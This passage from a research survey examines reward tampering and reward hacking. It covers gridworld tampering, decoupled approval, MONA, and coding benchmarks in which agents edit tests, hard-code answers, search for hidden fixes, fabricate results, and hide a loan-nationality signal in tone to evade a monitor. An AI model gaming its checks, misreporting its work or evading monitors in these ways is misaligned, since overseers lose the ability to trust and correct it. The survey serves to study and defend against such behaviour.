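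Shah concedes most of this in the comments on Armstrong's post. He had claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior, and he agreed that assistance games don't come close to solving the problem of people who learn new preferences. His narrower claim seems right, and it still rules out the pointless question and the refusal to ask. But the hard part is then getting the prior and the model of human behaviour right, and a mistake in either may be difficult to notice.

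Even a good model of human goals may not be enough, because the robot also has to know how people communicate them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the prior, and notes that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy. If Alice says nothing while the robot packs apples, her silence is informative only if she would have objected had she wanted bananas. Real people don't follow the same policy as a robot's training partner. In the 2019 experiment, the assistants helped their human partners, but scores were lower than with the simulated partners they had trained with.

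The standard game has only one human, so it also leaves out the child's original difficulty of two parents who disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different goals. Here the people can do the rigging, since each may exaggerate or misrepresent a preference to pull the robot towards a favourite option. In one version, people first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among several options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. Anyone who demonstrates a false preference has to accept a worse option while doing so, which reduces the incentive to mislead.

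## Changing the answer, and training methods that remove the reason to

The child who takes the career question to the more convenient parent doesn't change either parent's opinion. An agent with more influence could commit reward tampering by changing an opinion, forging a reply, or rewriting the program that turns replies into reward. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will prevent this as agents become more capable, so they look for training objectives under which tampering gains the agent nothing.

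### Three places to tamper

Besides rewriting the reward function, as in the Super Mario example, an agent can change the feedback that trains it. In one hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing it. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

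Their running example is a gridworld called rocks and diamonds. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. The agent flips the sign of a θ by stepping on its square. The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the signs start reversed. A user stands on another square and corrects both signs if the agent passes.

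The agent can therefore tamper with the function by stepping on a θ square, and with the feedback by walking around the user. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent flips the sign for diamonds, so that both signs are +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 at every step, while the function its designers intended would give 0.

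### The path that creates the incentive

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram shows the agent's decisions, its rewards, and other relevant factors, with an arrow from each item to any other it can affect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

Write *A*₁ for the agent's first action, *S*₂ for the state of the world afterwards, Θ₂ for the reward function afterwards, and *R*₂ for the reward. Two chains lead from the action to the reward:

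$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The agent can raise its reward by moving a diamond, through the chain that includes *S*₂, or by flipping a sign, through the chain that includes Θ₂. The designers want the agent to earn its reward only by changing the state.

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, an agent has nothing to gain by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

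### Judging plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to cut the chain through Θ₂ in 2007, while he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent imagines where each plan would lead and scores those future states with the reward function it has now. At step *k*, its objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

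Here *m* is the last step. The agent can't alter Θ*ₖ*, because it was set before the agent acted. In the gridworld, the starting function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. By that function, flipping the diamond's sign and collecting both objects would score 0, while collecting only the rock would score 1. The agent therefore doesn't change the signs.

A longer chain may remain, because a change to the reward function also changes what the agent does next:

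$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

Suppose the agent takes this into account. It can foresee that once the user has corrected the signs, it will push in the diamond and leave out the rock, which its present function scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user. If it instead plans as though its present function will never change, as Everitt and colleagues also suggest for learning processes that people can modify, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it switches goals when the signs change. With one rock and one diamond available, the results are:

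| Agent | Behaviour | Reward received per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Flips the diamond sign and collects both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Uses its current function and anticipates its own change | Avoids the user and collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Uses its current function and ignores its own change | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that anticipates its own change does worst by the designers' standard. It has no incentive to tamper with its reward function to improve its score, but it has an incentive to protect a bad function from correction. If the function were good, this incentive would be useful, because the agent would guard the function against accidents.

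The agent that ignores its own change gets the right result partly by luck, because the user is on its direct route. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks indefinitely. An agent that treats the intended reward as an unknown fact, like the robot in an assistance game, would visit the user first.

The method also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might rewrite its function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. The agent also needs a model of the world and a reward function it can apply to imagined states. An agent that can read its reward function can apply it this way, but one that can only query it usually can't.

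### Fake diamonds on the lens

Scoring plans by the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from giving that function false inputs, because the function rewards a fake diamond as much as a real one. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

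One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that an agent that visited the special square can be denied the reward. A suitable reward function always exists if some fixed plan reliably does the task, because the designers could reward only that exact plan, although if they knew the plan they could program it directly.

The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that predicts its future observations well has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because the pictures can come off again. This remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. If a list of numbers (0.9, 0.1) means "probably a diamond" in one version of the agent's model and "probably a rock" in the next, the same reward function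 will encourage opposite behaviour. Finding out which of a neural network's millions of internal numbers represent the diamonds is a hard research problem.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can corrupt any feedback it gets and change what the feedback is about. The agent learns from *approval*, a score that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent therefore learns to take the action with the highest approval, without adding up future rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

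Approval doesn't prevent tampering by itself. If an action interferes with the supervisor's score, and the agent then receives a score for that same action, the interference raises its own mark. The supervisor could avoid this by scoring each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. *Decoupled approval* gets a similar effect without the wait:

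1. In state *s*, the agent draws an action *a* from its policy.
2. It separately draws a second action *k* from the same policy. This is the query.
3. It carries out *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*.
4. It receives the supervisor's score for *k*, including any corruption that *a* caused.
5. It changes the probability of *k* according to that score. It learns nothing directly about *a*.

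In the policy gradient version, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s), \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here δ(*s*, *k*) is the supervisor's true score for the query, *c*<sub>s′</sub> is the corruption, and η is the learning rate. The gradient points in the direction that makes *k* more likely, so a high score makes the agent choose *k* more often.

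Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without any corruption. Because the agent draws *a* and *k* separately, the average effect of the corruption is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \times \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right]$$

The factor on the right is always zero because action probabilities must add up to 1, so raising every action's score by the same amount can't make them all more likely. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query.

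### A worked example

Suppose the agent can either work, which is truly worth 1, or tamper, which is worth 0 but adds 10 to the supervisor's feedback. With ordinary feedback, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

With decoupled queries, there are four cases. If the agent chooses each action half the time, they are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Score if tampering raises all feedback | Score if tampering raises only its own |
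|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | 1 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | 10 |

When tampering raises all feedback, the average feedback is (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for queries about working and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for queries about tampering, which restores the true difference of 1. If the agent tampers with probability *p*, the averages are 1 + 10*p* and 10*p*, so the difference is 1 for any *p*.

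Individual updates can still be badly wrong, because a query about tampering sometimes scores 10 and a query about working sometimes scores 1. The agent needs many samples to detect the difference of 1 amid swings of 10.

In the last column, where the assumption fails, queries about working average 1 and queries about tampering average 5, so the incentive to tamper returns. Uesato and colleagues call such tampering self-aggrandizing. With a human supervisor, for example, an assistant could talk its user into enjoying flattery, which would raise the user's score for flattery but not for anything else.

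Even here, decoupling helps somewhat. With ordinary feedback, tampering scores 10 however rare it is, but with decoupled feedback, queries about tampering average 10*p*, where *p* is the fraction of the time the agent tampers. That average exceeds the score of 1 for working only if the agent tampers more than 10 percent of the time, so an agent that starts below that threshold will tend to learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that this effect could lead to a guarantee under weaker assumptions, but they don't prove one.

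They ran a small test with the numbers 1, 0 and 10, which exposed a subtler problem with the Q-learning version. When the agent favours tampering during training, it both asks about tampering more often and inflates the feedback more often, so most of the inflated scores go into its estimate for tampering. The correction is to make each update larger when the query was unlikely. Over 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected version preferred working to tampering on at least 80 percent of steps in 98 percent of runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 percent of runs, Q-learning with ordinary approval in none, and the policy gradient version, which doesn't need the correction, in 95 percent.

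### Feedback made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a three-dimensional world for testing tampering. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that it can't touch. In REALab, the agent learns from feedback represented by the distance between two blocks on the floor, and it can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

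Uesato and colleagues ran their main tests on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the attempt, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an attempt as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. The approval scores came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and didn't penalise tampering.

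| Training method | Attempts with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

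In videos, the ordinary agent goes straight to the blocks, carries them off and ignores the apples. The approval agents collect apples until their route brings them next to a block, and then they grab it. They consider only the immediate score, so they have a reason to tamper only when it takes a single move. The decoupled agents mostly keep collecting apples. Their remaining tampering seems largely accidental, since the agent with secure rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of attempts.

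Before training, the detector caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. But an agent that trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, nudging each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of attempts.

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval, which cut tampering from 78 percent to 18 or 26 percent, and decoupling removed much of the rest. The approval agents had a large advantage in this comparison because their supervisor already knew how good every action was. On another task, Seek-Avoid, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, all the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 percent of attempts, and decoupling made no clear difference.

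Blocks are also an easy test of decoupling. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use them to shift its feedback by a constant, but can't permanently raise the feedback only for particular actions, which is the kind of corruption that breaks the guarantee. The task also doesn't require the agent to touch the blocks, while a personal assistant can't do its job without influencing the person who rates it. A real supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent didn't take, without seeing their results.

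### Rewarding the steps

An agent that learns only from immediate approval has no reason to prepare a later hack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for language models. It focuses on *multi-step* reward hacks, which require at least two steps, because people may not recognise the first step as part of a hack.

*Process-based feedback* seems like a natural answer. Instead of rewarding only the final result, an overseer also rewards each step for how sensible it looks. However, ordinary reinforcement learning still gives each step credit for everything that follows, so it favours steps that look sensible and also set up a hack. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA) changes the credit as well:

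$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent choosing a step has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

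In their first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. That grade carried a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose the model's code passes 60 percent of a thorough set of tests and 100 percent of a trivial set, and both sets are correct:

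| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. In ten runs of each method with identical feedback, MONA produced lower measured rewards but better code. But as the table shows, MONA gives the model no reason to write thorough tests either. It doesn't change the model's existing habits, so good results depend on those habits being reasonable or on an overseer who also rewards coverage.

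### A loan decision hidden in the tone

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

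With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the model's rewrite of the application was favorable, citing her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the rewrite cited "very little disposable income" instead. The monitor rarely flagged this. When the researchers swapped nationalities across the data, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. In all five runs, the MONA model gave up the extra reward available from using nationality and reached roughly the best score possible without it.

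This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

The hack also returned under MONA when the approval depended on results. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewritten application, and used the outcome as approval for the rewriting. The agent learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen model. Training still optimized one step at a time, but the approval now included the later reward. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks useful without seeing what it leads to.

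Consulting a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer sets up a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high score, leading the overseer to approve a hack that nobody has explained. In the extreme case, an overseer who plays out the whole task in the real world and approves each step based on its eventual reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

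### What short-sightedness costs

The third experiment used a gridworld in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, so, ignoring any discount, the hack earns more than the intended behavior if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

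Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent looked. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, while agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, short-sighted agents began to fail at the task, and agents that looked a moderate distance ahead did better. This suggests that designers can trade some safety for performance, but the approval in this experiment came from a policy that already did the task correctly. On a real task, designers would have no such policy and might not know how far ahead an agent can safely look.

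In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future return of an optimal policy, the MONA agent is optimal too. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better than a perfect imitation of that expert, because it can choose the best next step at every point. But it will probably not find a good plan that its overseer can't recognise. AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to leading Go players and turned out to be brilliant, would be hard to learn this way.

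A shorter horizon also doesn't guarantee less hacking, since a short-sighted agent may take the first step of a hack for other reasons. In one constructed decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Agents also don't always learn the hack under ordinary training. In an auction game, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including signals hidden in their bids, but went back to bidding normally, which is also how they bid under MONA.

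In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They also warned that training against a weak monitor leaves the behaviour that the monitor can't detect, and compared it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. The REALab agent that learned to nudge its blocks is a clear example.

MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could skip solving the problem and write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers can make the steps smaller until an overseer can judge each one, although the steps might have to be very small for a very capable agent. Decoupling wouldn't help here, because nobody has tampered with the feedback and the code did pass the tests.

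## Language-model agents that can see how they are graded

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. In training, its reward usually comes from tests. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, developers take a *repository*, the folder that holds a program's code and its history of changes, and restore it to a date before someone fixed a known bug. The agent gets the old code and a description of the bug. The *grader* then runs tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and the agent earns the reward if its version passes. The tests are a proxy for the true reward, which is a correct fix.

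A language model can read the test file, work out what would pass, and write that, so it doesn't need a reward machine to use this reward.

### What a visible test gives away

Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the task description doesn't say whether to include the first day. A visible test that expects 5 for Monday to Friday shows that it should. An agent that can't see the test might write a sensible function that returns 4 and fails. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares agents that could see the tests from earlier requests with agents that couldn't. The visible tests helped agents avoid breaking features that already worked, and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

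From the same test, the agent can also see that a function could pass by storing the answer 5 for those two dates. If there are 20 visible tests, a function that stores 20 answers earns the full reward without being able to count working days. An agent that couldn't see the tests would have to guess every answer to write that function.

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them without even storing the answers. To prevent this, many graders restore the original tests before scoring, or score the code on separate hidden tests. Agents may still try to edit the tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, counts a submission that changes only test files as reward hacking but notes that such edits usually don't work.

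Hidden tests catch programs that only return stored answers, but they also fail honest programs that have bugs. For example, a working-days function that mishandles leap years might pass every visible test and fail a hidden one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by breaking the stated task. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A language model altered the tests in two ways. In the one-off version of each task, it changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the conflicting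 version, it kept the right answer and added a test that required a different one. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original fix or the unchanged code could pass.

Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test. Eight models from 2025 attempted the tasks, with up to ten submissions each and a report on the failed tests after every submission. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent.

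Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access and the rules for submitting. They measured cheating on the altered SWE-bench tasks and honest success on the originals:

| Change | Cheating | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests instead of editable ones | Falls to near zero | Falls |
| Read-only tests instead of editable ones | Falls most for models that mainly edit tests | Recovers from the loss caused by hiding |
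| Several submissions instead of one | Average rises from 33% to 38% | Average rises from 80% to 83% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Falls slightly |

Making tests read-only works well against some models and poorly against others. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each for more than 14 percent of their cheating, and three of those methods involve writing code that behaves specially under test. At least 42 percent of GPT-5's cheating therefore didn't depend on editing tests. If it kept to the same mix of methods, it would still cheat about 23 percent of the time or more with read-only tests.

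Hiding the tests stopped hacks from succeeding and cut the pass rate to near zero, but the pass rate doesn't measure whether agents still looked for hacks. An agent that can't see a wrong expected answer has almost no way to produce it. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the few remaining passes came from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

### Tasks with an honest solution

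Real tasks can usually be done honestly, and so can those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). The benchmark tested 13 models on four kinds of task, such as searching server logs or making a program faster, with ten instances of each kind and six steps per task. In the ordinary environment, grading scripts and background data files were in the same workspace as the task, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks. The hardened environment removed some of those files, protected the grader and checked each step more strictly.

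Hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The 6.5 percent presumably includes harder or longer tasks, since the 13 models' main exploit rates average only 4.6 percent. Because the hardened environment combined several changes, the result doesn't isolate the effect of access. Restricting file access alone reduced exploits by 36.9 percent, and protecting the grader alone reduced them by 41.5 percent.

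In one task, an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. The model o3 instead used two commands to copy the answers from a file that already contained them. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the task as intended. Legitimate solutions didn't need that file, whereas hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* also hid information about what the program had to do.

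Whether copying from that file was a hack is debatable. The instructions said only to complete the task with the tools provided, and an employee who found an index to a huge log would probably use it. Other cases are harder to excuse. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would evaluate its submission, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up accuracy figures for a machine-learning model it had never trained.

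Showing an agent more of the tests can also help. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. The researchers measure reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

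They then expanded the visible test set with tests that combine features, and left the hidden set unchanged. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database program, grew by 25 points for a C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the feedback to guide it, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

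Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores was not deliberate cheating. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its features worked separately but not together. In the C compiler task, however, an agent wrote 2,900 lines that stored the right output for each visible test, which scored 97 percent on the visible tests and 0 on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

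### Three ways to detect a hack

Every measured rate of reward hacking depends on how the researchers detect it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three detection methods on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a blank solution, the tests and the script that runs them, and it could edit all four. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem, flagged any change to the test files, and asked language models to judge the finished code. People then reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

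Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Their tests either contradicted the description or accepted only one of several correct answers. The results for three commercial coding agents were:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct, 145 clear problems | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Stored answers, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
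| Altered the tests, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers, nine ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Gabor and colleagues count the shortcuts in the fourth row as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because a partial solution may be an agent's best effort. Counting them as reward hacking would raise Claude Code's rate on the clear problems from about 2 percent to about 23 percent.

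The three methods often gave different results. Of the fourteen submissions that passed every visible test but failed a held-back one, seven were hacks, three were shortcuts, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-back tests also missed some cases, since three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test and some of its attempts to store answers were so incomplete that they failed the visible tests as well. The check for edited files mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after a correct program had passed, which looks more like tidying up than cheating.

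Language models were the best detectors. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. On the nine ambiguous ones, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, though most of those cases were arguable. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only submissions that at least one method had flagged, so the figures would omit any hack that all three missed. The programs being judged were also short. In *ImpossibleBench*, similar monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. One agent there convinced the monitor that it had matched a wrong test to keep the program compatible with older code.

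### Searching for the answer elsewhere

Hiding the tests doesn't stop agents from looking for them. Gui tested eight recent models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 hard faults from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read the repository but not change it. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find.

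Nearly every model looked anyway. Agents typically began by analysing the code and, when they got stuck, searched the project's history for the official fix. Some then searched deleted records, and after that the rest of the computer, for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models made what Gui classes as an attempt. Opus 4.8 did so on only one task, and Gui regards that search as ordinary engineering because the task was to repair the build system.

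That exception points to a weakness in the count. Gui puts listing a computer's installed software in the most serious category, although it is a normal step in fixing many faults. A single attempt in any of three runs is also enough to mark a task. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. One model recognised that it was in a benchmark, guessed that the fix might still be in the original repository, and searched for it there. Finding the official fix would be an excellent result for a user who only wants the fault repaired, but it is cheating when the purpose is to train or measure the agent's ability to work out the fix itself.

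The study reports attempts and has no comparison group with visible tests, so it can't establish whether hiding the tests made agents search more or less. But it shows that agents can try often even when their success rate is near zero, as it was in *ImpossibleBench*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a subtler version, in which an agent reasons about the hidden tests and the grading procedure while deciding what to submit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked.

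### Exploits that spread through shared code

An agent can also learn about a grader's weaknesses from another agent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first exposed small models to documents about how graders with known weaknesses work, then trained them on such a grader. They used two of these models as sources. Other models saw 3, 5 or 10 passing programs that a source had written for different tasks, then wrote their own.

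The researchers counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one. One source had learned an exploit that looks like ordinary set-up code for tests, while the other's looked out of place in a solution. The share of hacked programs varied enormously between models:

| Model that saw the code | Looks like set-up code, 3 examples | Looks like set-up code, 10 examples | Looks out of place, 3 examples | Looks out of place, 10 examples |
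|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

A model with a high rate may have copied a teammate's set-up code without working out what the code did, rather than deciding to cheat. The gap between the two exploits supports this explanation, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because strong models also copied the more conspicuous exploit.

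Hu and colleagues also removed the source and let each agent learn from the previous agent's passing programs. Across the full set of tasks, honest programs gradually reduced the share of hacks, but on tasks that a model usually could not solve honestly, the hacks often persisted, and in one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents they increased.

A short calculation with the quantities in their analysis explains the difference. Suppose a small fraction *x*<sub>t</sub> of the passing programs are hacks, and each new agent sees *k* of them, drawn at random. It sees a hack with probability of about *kx*<sub>t</sub>. Let θ₁ be the chance that it copies the exploit after seeing one, and *u*₀ its chance of passing when it sees none. If no agent invents the exploit independently, the next fraction is roughly

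$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\, x_t$$

With *k* = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, the fraction is multiplied by 0.625 at each step if agents pass 80 percent of the time without the exploit, and by 2.5 if they pass only 20 percent of the time. It grows in the second case because fewer honest programs pass, even though the agents are no more inclined to copy.

The exploit also spread through shared memory and written plans, so an agent could receive it without ever opening the grader. Fewer hacks got through when either the coding agent or a separate reviewer checked the code, but reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

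### Temptation, training or unclear instructions

Access explains much of how a single agent's behavior varies between environments. The clearest case is o3, which copied the answers when they were in the folder and otherwise did the work. But agents with identical access also behave very differently from one another, which access can't explain. In Thaman's ordinary environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits, while o3 used them 11.8 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 percent.

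Earlier training probably accounts for much of that difference. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's politics, through flattery, to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it on a task it had not been trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14 percent), and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to conceal the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

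The effect was tiny and the tasks were artificial. Later evidence comes from more ordinary training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning. On Thaman's tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for V3. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on others, which fits, since much of the training used code and mathematics.

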